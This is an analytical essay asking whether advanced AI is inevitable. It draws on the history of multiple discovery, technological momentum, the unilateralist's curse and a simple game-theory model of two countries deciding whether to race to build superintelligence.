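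These lists, though long, can't show how common multiple discovery is, because their compilers went looking for it. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews several attempts to measure its frequency. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics in mathematics and the natural sciences, 63% said that someone else had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers. Only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project, from which Clancy estimates a risk of about 2.5% per project. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein structure in a single databank before they publish. They found independent discovery for 2.9% of proteins. The rate for patents is far lower. The American patent office used to open a special proceeding when two applicants claimed the same invention. Between 1998 and 2014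 it decided 1,329 of these, against about 6.3 million successful applications, or roughly 0.02%.

However, few people race to produce the average paper or patent, so it is a poor guide to advanced AI. Hill and Stein found that many more teams worked on proteins that looked important beforehand. The most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. Clancy concludes that the main trunk of scientific and technical knowledge is robust but the positions of its branches and twigs are not.

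Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, found something similar for famous inventions in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025). He took about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from a Wikipedia list and searched for rivals to each inventor. In 105 cases, someone else had at least described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked, and in 72 cases (38%), more than one inventor had succeeded or come close. Potter often had to guess whether one inventor had copied another. Even so, his figures are far higher than those for ordinary papers and patents, and he suspects this is partly because important problems attract more inventors.

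Many people already consider advanced AI an important goal, so this evidence supports the view that no single laboratory is indispensable. If Bell had never worked on the telephone, Gray would probably have introduced it. But the case doesn't show what would have happened if a law had stopped Bell, Gray and everyone else. Multiple discovery is therefore good evidence that one developer can't prevent AI by stopping alone, but much weaker evidence about a coordinated pause, which would stop the other developers too.

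### What separate societies developed

Comparing whole civilisations might seem to answer this objection. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for over 10,000 years. Both had irrigated farming, street grids, woven cotton, currency, the concept of zero and tax collectors. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. They compare this to the eyes of vertebrates and of cephalopods such as the octopus, which evolved separately but work in much the same way.

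In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, a co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, uses the wheel as a counterexample. Barnett and colleagues count it among the inventions that separate civilisations share, but Drago notes that people in ancient Mexico and Central America put wheels on toys and didn't use them for transport. The Maya built raised, paved roads, one over sixty miles long, but had no carts. Historians often explain this by the lack of animals to pull them. Drago replies that people can push wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. He also mentions a Greek machine for tracking the heavens, built in the second century BC, and says that nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD.

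A determinist can answer that wheels are now common in Mexico. Drago considers this reply unfalsifiable, because a determinist can say of any missing technology that it hasn't arrived yet. He is right that a prediction without a date can't be falsified. But his examples don't rule out convergence over several thousand years, and he accepts that civilisations converge on technologies all the time.

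The comparison with the Aztecs is also very weak evidence about timing. The Spanish had iron tools, guns and ocean-going ships in 1519, and the Aztecs had none of these. Even if both societies were on the same path, they were more than two thousand years apart in their use of iron. A gap that size matters a great deal to a government deciding whether it could delay a technology by ten years, even if it may not matter to someone describing the whole of human history.

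Modern wars provide a better test, because the two sides began with the same scientific knowledge and then largely stopped sharing it. Clancy describes research on the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and the share of citations to papers from the other side fell by 85%. The two sides' research topics grew less similar each year until the war ended. The Cold War lasted much longer. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been unable to solve a problem for twenty years, and nobody he asked in America could help. After the Cold War, he asked a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

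Neither case shows that a major technology would have stayed undiscovered. Clancy says it is far from clear that the arrival of Soviet ideas transformed the quality of mathematics elsewhere, perhaps because the most important results were already known abroad or because both sides had found them. Both cases are consistent with his conclusion that two separate scientific communities are likely to reach the biggest discoveries but can differ for decades in the rest of what they know.

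### Late inventions and unsettled designs

A list of multiple discoveries doesn't show what people could have invented but didn't, or which inventions came centuries after they became possible. In 1733 John Kay patented the flying shuttle, which let a weaver send the thread across a wide loom by jerking a cord. Weavers had been passing shuttles through by hand for thousands of years. The historian Anton Howes points out that Kay's device needed no new science or materials, only some wood and string, so a weaver could have built it long before.

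Allan Dafoe, the political scientist now at Google DeepMind, gives a more modern example in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He thinks someone could have invented the seat belt before the car and had it ready when cars became common. Instead, people waited decades for it. Delays like these count against the claim that inventions follow quickly once their prerequisites exist, because an invention also needs someone who sees the problem and thinks it worth solving.

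If some inventions come later than they need to, people may be able to change the order in which technologies arrive. Drago argues that nothing requires programmers to develop tools for cyberattacks before tools for defence, just as nobody needs bigger arrows to build a bigger shield. His main example is renewable energy. Governments and investors paid for wind and solar power before it could compete with fossil fuels on cost, which it now does. Researchers call the effort to bring safer technologies forward *differential technological development*.

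Dafoe considers this idea very important and thinks the field of AI safety depends on it, but he doubts that anyone can act on it often. A planner would have to identify two routes that could both work, find that others were neglecting the better one, and predict where each would lead. He points out that knowing one workable next step in a technology is enough to found a successful business, so few people will know of two. He also suspects that historians exaggerate how far early choices commit a society to one path, since some technologies were much more practical than their rivals.

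Other scholars have focused on the form a technology takes. In a 1984 paper, the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker used the early bicycle as an example of *social constructivism*, the view that people's interests and disagreements shape technology. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s because it was fast and daring. Many women and older riders found it dangerous and considered it a failed design. Manufacturers tried many alternatives before the low "safety" bicycle won. The air-filled tyre began as a way to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists didn't care about vibration and accepted the tyre only after it proved faster. Someone in 1880 would have had trouble predicting the modern bicycle from the machinery available.

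Yet the safety bicycle did win almost everywhere, and its basic design has lasted over a century. A constructivist can use the story by looking at twenty years of it, and a determinist by looking at a hundred and fifty. Dafoe likewise noticed that researchers who study individual decisions in detail usually conclude that people shape technology, while those who study long periods usually find that it follows its own course. He compares the second group to someone who notices that high tides follow the Moon without knowing why. Scientists who study how wind and stones make waves would be wrong to dismiss that pattern just because they can't see the Moon pushing water.

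The timing matters for AI because Barnett and colleagues also claim to know its final form, which is machines that replace workers. Their example is a robot that cleans a room by itself, since a company can build a thousand of them without hiring anyone. Drago would rather see tools that make people more productive, and powerful AI systems for particular fields, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Part of his case rested on how unreliable AI agents were in 2025, and their progress since has weakened it. He admits he can't guarantee that assistive AI would stay competitive. The history of invention doesn't settle this disagreement. Separate civilisations all found ways to write, but they wrote on clay, papyrus, bamboo and bark, so having the same purpose still left them free to choose the means.

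### Eventually, or within five years?

Bostrom (2009) gives the most careful statement of the cumulative premise in *The Future of Humanity*, where he calls it the *technological completion conjecture*. If "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", he conjectures, people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He reasons that a neglected technology becomes easier to develop as instruments and general knowledge improve, until even a tiny effort is enough. If superintelligence is physically possible, and is such a capability or the way to one, the conjecture implies that somebody will eventually build it unless research effectively stops.

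Bostrom explains that the conjecture could be false if some capability is too difficult to reach even with endless effort, or if people could develop a technology but never do, even though research continues in other fields. Permanent restraint would be an example of the second case, so anyone who uses the conjecture to prove that permanent restraint is impossible has already assumed the conclusion. The reasoning behind the conjecture does point to a real difficulty for any ban, which is that the forbidden technology gets easier to build while the ban lasts.

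Bostrom also allows that research funding can bring one capability forward and delay another, that the consequences may depend on the order of invention, and that people might obtain a capability and never use it. He notes that someone could agree with him about the importance of technology and still think that, if history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might have come at a very different time or not at all. He compares the long-term future to a journey on which we may not know where a traveller will be after one hour but do know where she will be after five.

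In *On Inevitability*, the blogger Fernando Borretti (2026) objects to the way people move between these two kinds of prediction. He says that "inevitable" covers the entire future, and that almost anything will happen in so long a time, including human extinction. It doesn't follow that people should build superintelligence now. He compares that inference to saying, "I'm going to die someday, so why not today?" He proposes that anyone who calls a technology inevitable should attach a number of years. Superintelligence would be "10-inevitable", for example, if it were bound to arrive within ten years, and he denies that it is.

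Specifying a number of years also makes the evidence about multiple discovery easier to use. Clancy supposes that one researcher drops an idea and that there is a constant chance each year that someone else completes it. If that chance is 10%, which he suggests might be right for an important idea, there is only a 12% chance that nobody has completed it after twenty years. The table applies his method to other rates and periods.

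| Yearly chance that someone else succeeds | Nobody has after 5 years | Nobody has after 20 years | Nobody has after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 88% | 60% | 28% |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 17% | 0.08% | practically none |

At 10% a year, the discovery is almost certain to happen within fifty years but more likely than not to take longer than five. Clancy acknowledges that the real chance would change over time. It could rise as related knowledge accumulates, or fall as researchers move on to other subjects. An agreement that stopped most of the people working on the problem would lower it too.

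Even a convinced determinist may therefore see a point in delay. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues, accepts that a society's technology largely determines what kind of society it is. But it disputes their image of humanity as a stream running down to a valley floor, since plenty of the world's water isn't at the bottom of the sea and some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. The essay also argues that even when an outcome is inevitable, it matters how it comes about. Britain was going to lose both India and Canada, but Canada became independent slowly and peacefully, while the end of British rule in India displaced millions of people. The essay grants that slowing AI would mean losing lives that it might have saved, and asks those who want to speed it up to argue for that openly, without pretending that it is inevitable.

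### When AI became possible

Dafoe best explains why AI breakthroughs seem to arrive on schedule. Researchers understood *gradient descent*, which trains a neural network by adjusting its internal numbers little by little to reduce its errors, long before computing was cheap enough for the method to have much impact. Once it was, any doctoral student could experiment, and someone was likely to find out what worked before long. So he thinks a breakthrough can't come before enough compute exists, and is unlikely to come much later.

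Barnett and colleagues date one such period using the revenue of Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips. They estimate that enough compute to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Two years is quick, but this is a single case, and the starting date was partly a result of human choices. Nvidia's revenue depends on how many chips its customers decide to buy, and in recent years many of them have bought chips to build AI.

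Drago points to other choices that sped up AI. Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, although he thinks secrecy would have been more profitable. OpenAI started as a nonprofit, and donors who didn't expect a return promised it a billion dollars. Drago believes such decisions brought general AI decades closer. This is a guess, and if Dafoe is right, cheap compute would have led others to the same methods fairly soon. Even a few years' difference would matter to anyone who wants time for safety research.

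Building the strongest models also takes far more than a doctoral student's budget. Borretti writes that companies have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars to push the frontier slightly forward, and that very few people know how to do it. He counts only two frontier companies, both in the same city, which leaves out Google DeepMind and the Chinese developers. Even with those included, the developers are few and easy to find, and no lone inventor could replace them as Gray could have replaced Bell. This may not last, because as computing gets cheaper, more people will be able to afford what only the largest companies can do today, and a pause that relies on the high cost of AI will become harder to maintain.

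Accumulated knowledge and machinery fix the order of the steps that depend on one another, and they set a rough earliest date for each step but no latest date. Weavers had wood and string for thousands of years before Kay built his shuttle, and a data centre full of chips will not train a superintelligence until somebody decides to use it for that. To show that there is also a latest date, a determinist has to explain why people will act as soon as they can. Dafoe accepts the old saying that technology "merely opens the door", and his explanation is that military and economic competition "forces us through".

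## If progress comes from many small choices, can anyone still decide?

Dafoe thinks competition makes people build what they can. Under the small-choices premise, people instead arrive at advanced AI through thousands of minor decisions about other things. Economists and historians have described older cases of this pattern.

In the 1950s a railway carried passengers to Ithaca, New York. It ran in every season, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people drove, flew or took the bus when they could. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) recounts how the railway closed the line in May 1959 for lack of revenue, which dismayed the travellers who had been avoiding it. Alfred Kahn, an economist at Cornell University in Ithaca, wrote about the closure in 1966 and called the problem the *tyranny of small decisions*.

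Each traveller had only decided how to make one trip, and no single trip could close a railway. The company had to decide whether to run trains at all, and it could judge demand only by ticket sales. Nobody had asked the residents what a reliable winter train was worth to them. Kahn proposed a test based on how much each resident would have pledged every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the service. If the pledges came to more than people actually spent on tickets, the market had failed. Kahn thought it had, judging by what he would have pledged himself.

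Kahn's argument supports part of the small-choices premise, since it shows how a large outcome can come about without anyone choosing it. But he pointed out that a hundred customers who each choose the same option would not necessarily have voted for the combined result. By the same reasoning, people who use a chatbot every day have not agreed that superintelligence should be built.

A government can also ask the question that the small decisions leave out. In 1982, the ecologist William Odum applied Kahn's idea to the coastal marshes of Connecticut and Massachusetts. Almost half of them had disappeared between 1950 and 1970, because hundreds of owners converted small tracts to other uses. Odum proposed that a higher authority decide about the marshes as a whole. Connecticut had already done something like this in 1969, when it began to require all landowners to get a state permit before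 filling or dredging tidal wetland.

### From a research paper to a data centre

The history of ChatGPT includes both small and large decisions. In June 2017 eight researchers at Google published "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer. They tested it mainly on translation. OpenAI built its first GPT model on the design in 2018 and made much larger versions over the next two years. In November 2022 it added a chat window to one of its models and released it free as a "research preview". Analysts estimated that it had 100 million users two months later. Offices bought subscriptions, programmers connected the models to their own software, and Microsoft invested billions of dollars more in OpenAI. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres over four years, starting in Abilene, Texas.

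The small-choices premise describes customers and most researchers quite well, but it doesn't describe the people who approve the spending. The translation researchers did not decide to build in Abilene. Neither did a student who asked ChatGPT to improve a cover letter, although she added slightly to the demand that made building there look profitable, just as a traveller who took the bus helped to close the railway. But the executives who released ChatGPT, invested in OpenAI and announced Stargate knew they were making large decisions. Kahn noticed the same difference in ordinary markets, where a business's decision is typically bigger than a customer's because the business has to add up many purchases over a long period.

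### Momentum

Those people may still find it hard to change course. Thomas Hughes, a historian who studied the spread of electric power between 1880 and 1930, used the term *technological momentum* for the resistance to change that a large system acquires once it is in wide use. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) explains that by then engineers have learned one way of working, factories make parts for the system, and banks have a financial stake in it. Other paths remain open but become much harder to take. Hughes wrote that large systems "do not become autonomous; they acquire momentum", as quoted in reading notes in Fandom's *The Social Construction of Facts and Artifacts*.

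The essay *Momentum* takes a gloomier view of the same idea. Americans who adopted the private car built remote suburbs and dismantled their public transport. The dense old cities that buses and trolleys had served no longer exist, so residents can't simply go back to public transport. The essay accepts that technology itself determines nothing but argues that even political authorities struggle to steer systems this large. It therefore advises developing countries to study other countries' mistakes before they commit themselves.

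Hughes's evidence from London is more encouraging about governments' power to decide, though it also shows the drawbacks of intervening. In the early twentieth century, Chicago had one consolidated electricity supply with several large power stations. Greater London had 65 electrical utilities, 70 generating stations and 10 different frequencies, so a Londoner might use different kinds of electricity at home and at the office. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, Hughes (1991) found nothing wrong with British science or engineering and traced the difference to a series of laws, beginning in 1882, that kept each supply within the boundaries of a local authority. Parliament wanted local governments to be able to regulate or buy the systems in their areas.

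So lawmakers shaped what dozens of separate companies built, and Londoners got expensive electricity and slower industrial growth as a result. The arrangement became harder to change over time, but in 1926 Parliament set up a central board to build a national grid with a standard frequency, and the local systems had to adapt over the following years.

AI companies have built up momentum quickly by signing long contracts for electricity, borrowing against future revenue and training thousands of engineers in a single family of methods. But much of their equipment ages faster than a power station or a suburb. The largest technology companies write off their servers over about five or six years, so they must keep deciding to buy more. A halt to training stronger models would also leave the existing equipment with some value, because the same data centres could keep running today's models for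 paying customers. Lenders who had counted on rapid growth would lose money and have good reason to oppose a halt, but they would lose less than if a government banned AI altogether.

### Too early, then too late

The British scholar David Collingridge explained in 1980 why people so often miss the best time to act. While a technology is young, they could control it easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes this as the standard statement of the *Collingridge dilemma*. The transformer, for example, was a better method of translation in 2017, and no regulator could have made a case for restricting it. Today many businesses depend on the models that came out of it.

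Taken literally, the dilemma would mean that nobody can ever control a technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, rejects this extreme version because experience refutes it. Industrial countries did clean up their cars, though they began only after putting millions of dirty ones on the road. The article adds that late control works only if nature can withstand the delay without sudden collapse or irreversible damage. People who fear superintelligence doubt that they would get a similar chance to correct mistakes after the fact.

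Nuclear power and civil aviation are more useful comparisons, because a rare failure in either can be disastrous and nobody can calculate every way it might happen. The article counts both as successes of risk management. Technically competent organisations run the equipment, nuclear plants are few and aircraft designs are highly standardised, and engineers can add several layers of protection. Control has been harder where the cause of harm was new, where the harm depended on how people responded to the technology, or where the technology was diffuse and loosely defined. Companies likewise train frontier AI models in a small number of very large facilities, but researchers are still learning how those models could cause harm, and customers can use them for almost anything. Training should therefore be easier to control than use.

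Collingridge also proposed ways round his dilemma, which Genus and Stirling think later writers have neglected. One was to keep options open, so that a society never relies on a single technology. He argued that a system of many small units leaves more freedom to change course than a few huge units with specialised and expensive infrastructure. By that standard the concentration of AI is a weakness, but the law article treats a small number of facilities as an advantage. Collingridge wanted societies to be able to replace a technology they had come to depend on. A pause only requires checking what developers do next, which is easier when there are few of them, and existing AI systems can stay in use.

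### When one is enough

Even among a few well-meaning developers, one could go ahead when it would be better not to. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of people who want only the common good, each of whom can take a step that would affect everyone. If each acts on her own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best, because it needs only one person who judges it too favourably. They call this the *unilateralist's curse*. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) compares it to an auction, where the bidder with the most optimistic estimate wins and so may pay too much.

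If each of *n* actors goes ahead with probability *p*, independently of the others, then each holds back with probability 1 − *p*. All of them hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Chance that each actor goes ahead | 3 actors | 5 actors | 10 actors | 100 actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% | 63% |
| 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% | over 99.9% |
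| 30% | 66% | 83% | 97% | practically certain |

The risk grows with time as well as with the number of developers. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of taking some reckless step each year, there is a 79% chance that at least one will take it within three years.

These figures assume that the actors decide independently. If ten developers always followed the same judgement, they would behave like one, and with a 10% chance each, the overall chance would stay at 10%. If they followed a shared judgement half the time and decided separately otherwise, it would be about 38%. AI developers do have a lot in common. In *On Inevitability*, Borretti notes that the few people able to advance the frontier keep moving between companies, and that the companies have adopted the same methods at about the same time. This makes a lone exception less likely, but if one company misjudges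 a danger, the others may well misjudge it too.

The formula is useful only for steps that most developers would refuse. All the leading companies are already training stronger models, so for ordinary training *p* is close to 1, and it makes little difference whether there are three companies or a hundred. The number of companies would matter much more after they had agreed to stop, or if most of them thought a particular experiment too dangerous.

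Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, under which people give weight to the judgement of others before acting alone. Armstrong accepts the theory but thinks that existing institutions often contain the problem. For example, he thinks a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch the dangers. He also doubts that a single city would start a project to cool the whole planet while the rest of the world objected. He makes exceptions for rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three groups.

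There is also a case for defying the majority. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not bear out their principle. Many useful inventions came from people most of their contemporaries thought were wrong. This is a good reason not to require general agreement before anyone starts a company or publishes a theory. That reason is weaker when one mistake could be irreversible, because society then can't discard the bad ideas and keep the good ones.

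### How many actors are there?

About ten developers, by a generous count, are training frontier AI models in 2026. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, as well as Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. For ten independent actors with a 10% chance each, the table gives 65%, which is too high for anyone relying on voluntary restraint but far from certain.

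The suppliers are fewer still. Nvidia designs most of the chips, although Google and Amazon also design their own. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce almost all of the fast memory that sits beside the processors. The American companies Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta pay for a large part of the data centres and together spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on construction and equipment. Borretti asks, "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" For now, a few dozen boards and executives make the decisions on which frontier training depends. Relying on so few suppliers also affects how a pause could be enforced.

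Open-weight models make it harder to count who gets to decide. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Developers cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. A year earlier, it had estimated a lag of roughly one year. Benchmark scores can overstate how capable a model is in practice, so the true gap may be wider.

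The size of *n* therefore depends on what the actors might do. Thousands of people could remove the safety training from an open-weight model, so even if each is very unlikely to do it, someone almost certainly will. Training a model beyond the present frontier still takes chips and money that only a few companies have.

The followers might also slow down without the leaders, even if the lag between them is short. They learn from the leaders' published methods, and some train their models on the leading models' answers. If the leaders stopped, the followers would probably catch up within months, but they would then have to find the next improvements themselves. And an open-weight release is itself a large decision, usually made by a company that could have kept the weights private.

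### "If I don't, someone else will"

A developer who gives this excuse is predicting what would happen if it left. Suppose that five equally able companies each have a 30% chance of achieving a certain advance this year. The table gives an 83% chance that at least one succeeds. If one company quits, the chance falls only to 76%, but if four quit, it falls to 30%. Each company can truthfully say that quitting on its own would change little, even though the companies could prevent the advance if they all quit.

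In practice, one company's exit could matter more or less than this. Its chips and staff might go to its rivals, which would cancel much of the effect. If it was three months ahead of everyone else, its exit might delay the frontier by about three months at first, and by more if the others had been copying it. Having fewer rivals might also reduce the pressure to hurry. The excuse is weakest when a new company uses it to justify entering the field. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they wanted people concerned about safety to be among the builders. They may have done good since, but they also added another frontier developer.

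The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined whether people are excused if the prediction is right and someone else would do the work anyway. His 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", describes a hundred armed bandits who raid a village of a hundred people, where each bandit steals a different villager's lunch. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's bowl of a hundred beans. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, so the bandits believe that none of them has harmed anybody, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concluded that people must count even imperceptible shares of a harm. Where a substitute would do the same thing, he looked instead at wider effects, such as the example a refusal sets.

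Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) deals with substitutes more directly. In one example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit argued that an act which makes no difference by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. Applied to AI developers, this would mean that a company cannot excuse its work by saying that others would have done the same. But the argument doesn't settle what a company should do if it has good reason to believe the others will continue, and it applies only if building advanced AI is harmful.

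Some philosophers defend the excuse in particular cases. William MacAskill argued in 2014 that a person may do more good by taking a well-paid but morally controversial job and giving away much of the salary, since someone else would otherwise do the job and keep the money. Bernard Williams described a harder case two years before Glover's paper. George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job developing them, and if he refuses, it will go to a man who would pursue the research more enthusiastically. Williams thought that a theory on which George should simply accept ignores what it means for a person to act on his own convictions.

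George's reason for accepting resembles the one safety-minded developers give, and it differs from "someone else will". If developers are interchangeable, it makes no difference who builds AI, and no company can claim credit for building it more carefully. A careful company can make AI safer by taking part only if developers differ, and it must then accept responsibility for everything its participation changes, including any increase in speed. A company may reasonably believe both that AI will arrive whether or not it takes part and that its own methods are safer, but it needs separate evidence about its methods to support the second belief.

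### Approvals that can be refused

Whatever excuse they give, the people in charge have to keep saying yes. Directors approve each year's budget for chips and buildings, and investors decide whether to provide more capital. A utility agrees to supply the electricity, and a local government grants permission to build. Somebody at the developer starts the training run and can stop it before it finishes. Momentum makes each refusal harder, and earlier approvals may have created contracts that are expensive to break, but those approvals don't add up to one decision that binds everybody from then on.

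However, most of these people can refuse only their own part. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large data centre called Project Blue, after residents objected to its use of water and electricity. The developer then pursued the project outside the city's control. The council had made a real decision, but it applied only to Tucson. Somebody would have to decide for every site where a company could train a stronger model to stop that model from being trained.

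## Does competition force every country and company to build AI?

If the competition premise is right, a country that refuses AI is in much the same position as Tucson was when it refused Project Blue, except that the country also falls behind whoever builds the technology instead. The most careful version of this idea is Allan Dafoe's *military–economic adaptationism*, which he published in 2015 and explained at length to 80,000 Hours about ten years later.

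Dafoe starts with a group of people who can live however they like. At that scale, he thinks, their ideas and decisions explain what they build. But a way of life needs resources to survive and more resources to spread, so the group eventually has to compete with its neighbours for them, and may have to fight. A new technology doesn't by itself force anyone to use it, but if one group uses it and gains an advantage, the others eventually have to adopt it too or lose their resources to that group. After several centuries, most remaining societies are ones that adopted the useful technologies, whether or not their members wanted to.

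This would explain why, as Dafoe had noticed, close-up studies of technology find choice while long-run studies find constraint. Wars are common over a thousand years but rare in any particular decade, so a historian reading the minutes of a company's meetings will seldom find evidence of military competition. People also act before a threat arrives. Dafoe compares them to aircraft engineers, who test a wing in a wind tunnel so that they don't have to learn from crashes. A government that modernises because it fears invasion is responding to competition, even if nobody ever invades. Dafoe admits that this makes the theory hard to test, because a historian could attribute the same decision to the government's ideology.

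He also acknowledges limits to the theory. Military competition has declined in modern times, although he thinks warnings about national security still influence governments. In his doctoral thesis he ranked the natural environment above military and economic competition, because a society can beat all its rivals and still ruin the conditions it depends on.

Competition favours a technology only if the people who use it gain an advantage, and a country that lost control of its own superintelligence would gain none. On this theory, countries have a strong reason to adopt AI systems that they can control, but no comparable reason to build ones that they can't. They may not see the difference in time, however, because competition eliminates a mistake only after somebody has made it.

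### Japan's guns and Perry's ships

Dafoe's main example is Japan. Portuguese traders brought firearms there in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them in huge numbers. The Tokugawa family unified the country in the early seventeenth century and ruled it in almost unbroken peace for about 250 years. As Dafoe tells it, the government gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the Japanese had forgotten how to make them.

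In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steam-powered warships to demand that Japan open itself to trade. Dafoe says that Perry demonstrated his cannon and gave the Japanese white flags to signal when they wanted a bombardment to stop. Perry promised to return the next year with more ships. Fifteen years of upheaval followed, ending in the Meiji Restoration of 1868, when a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Japan defeated Russia in a war less than forty years later.

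The belief that Japan gave up the gun comes largely from a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth. Kirkus Reviews called the episode "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock". Historians of Japan have mostly rejected Perrin's account. The Tokugawa government controlled guns strictly but didn't abolish them. Regional lords kept units of musketeers, gunsmiths kept working, and farmers owned many guns for hunting and for driving boar and deer off their fields. But Japanese guns hardly improved, because the lords had no wars to fight and so had little reason to pay for better weapons. In 1853 many soldiers still carried matchlocks much like their ancestors' guns.

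The corrected history is a poor example of restraint, because the Japanese never gave the technology up. But it fits Dafoe's theory quite well, since military innovation slowed when competition stopped and resumed very quickly when competition returned. Dafoe's interviewer pointed out that geography also helped, because a country on the open steppe could not have ignored its neighbours for so long.

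The comparison with AI is weaker. Perry already had his steamships, and they didn't endanger the country that built them, but nobody has built superintelligence yet, and its makers might lose control of it. Japan also maintained its isolation for more than two centuries. Even if competition eventually forces every country to adopt a technology, a far shorter delay would give researchers more time than any of them have asked for.

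### Competition and the speed of adoption

One case can't show how often competition has this effect. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad looked for a general pattern in nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. They calculated how fast the number of units per person grew each year for twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, which gave them more than 90,000 yearly changes.

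They then measured how unevenly power was divided among states, using each state's share of total population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, and energy use. They reasoned that when a few states hold most of the power, the others face fewer challenges from abroad and can more safely protect industries that a new technology would hurt. When power is more evenly spread, governments have more reason to fear their rivals and overrule those industries.

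The data fit this explanation. When power was one standard deviation less concentrated, a typical amount of variation for the period, countries increased their use of a technology by about 5.6% a year instead of 4.26%. At that rate, use doubles in about 13 years rather than 17. The estimate accounts for wars, civil wars, type of government and the spread of technology from nearby countries. The relationship was about a fifth stronger when Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, which are little help in a conflict.

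Sweden shows how this could happen. For more than 25 years, its parliament had refused to pay for railways, and private attempts to build them had failed. Then the Crimean War broke out in October 1853. Nobody attacked Sweden, but members of parliament began to worry about the country's defence and soon voted to invest heavily in railways, which a future finance minister compared to fortifications. By the early 1870s, the government was spending almost 15% of its revenue on railways.

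It is harder to show that competition caused the faster adoption. Changes in the balance of power came before changes in adoption and helped to predict them, while the reverse was not true, but Milner and Solstad accept that this only establishes the order of events. By the same estimate, competition made a large difference to how soon countries adopted new technologies, but their use would still have grown by about 2.9% a year with less competition, when power was one standard deviation more concentrated than average.

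Milner and Solstad studied how countries adopt technology, mostly technology they could get from abroad. For these twenty technologies, they found no link between the balance of power and the pace of invention, and building superintelligence would be an invention. They also warn that their theory may apply less well to the most advanced technologies and those with close military uses, because a few powerful states can cooperate to restrict them, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to limit the spread of nuclear technology.

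### A game for two countries

Whether two rivals could both hold back depends on what each expects to gain and lose. In a simple game, two countries each decide whether to build superintelligence or hold back. The table gives a country's payoff if nothing goes wrong, using illustrative numbers because nobody knows the real ones.

| | The other holds back | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| **It holds back** | 4 | 0 |
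| **It builds** | 10 | 5 |

If either country builds, there is also a probability *d* of a catastrophe, in which case both countries get −100 in place of the payoff in the table. The average results are then:

- both hold back: 4
- one builds alone: 10(1 − *d*) − 100*d* = 10 − 110*d* for the builder, and −100*d* for the other
- both build: 5(1 − *d*) − 100*d* = 5 − 105*d*

Both countries prefer a race to mutual restraint when 5 − 105*d* is more than 4, or when *d* is below 1/105 (about 1%). If its rival is holding back, a country does better by building when 10 − 110*d* is more than 4, or when *d* is below 6/110 (about 5.5%). If its rival is already building, a country gets 5 − 105*d* by building and −100*d* by holding back, so building is better unless catastrophe is certain.

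| Risk of catastrophe | Both hold back | Build alone | Both build | Hold back while the other builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4 | 9.45 | 4.48 | −0.5 |
| 3% | 4 | 6.7 | 1.85 | −3 |
| 10% | 4 | −1 | −5.5 | −10 |

At 0.5%, each country builds and neither regrets it. At 3%, they are in a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each does better by building whether or not the other does, so both build and get 1.85, although they would have got 4 if both had held back. Many people who call the race inevitable have this situation in mind. At 10%, neither country wants to build if the other holds back, because even a country that won the race would expect to end up worse off. They will still race if each expects the other to. Game theorists call this a *trust dilemma*, and mutual restraint is stable as long as each country expects the other to hold back.

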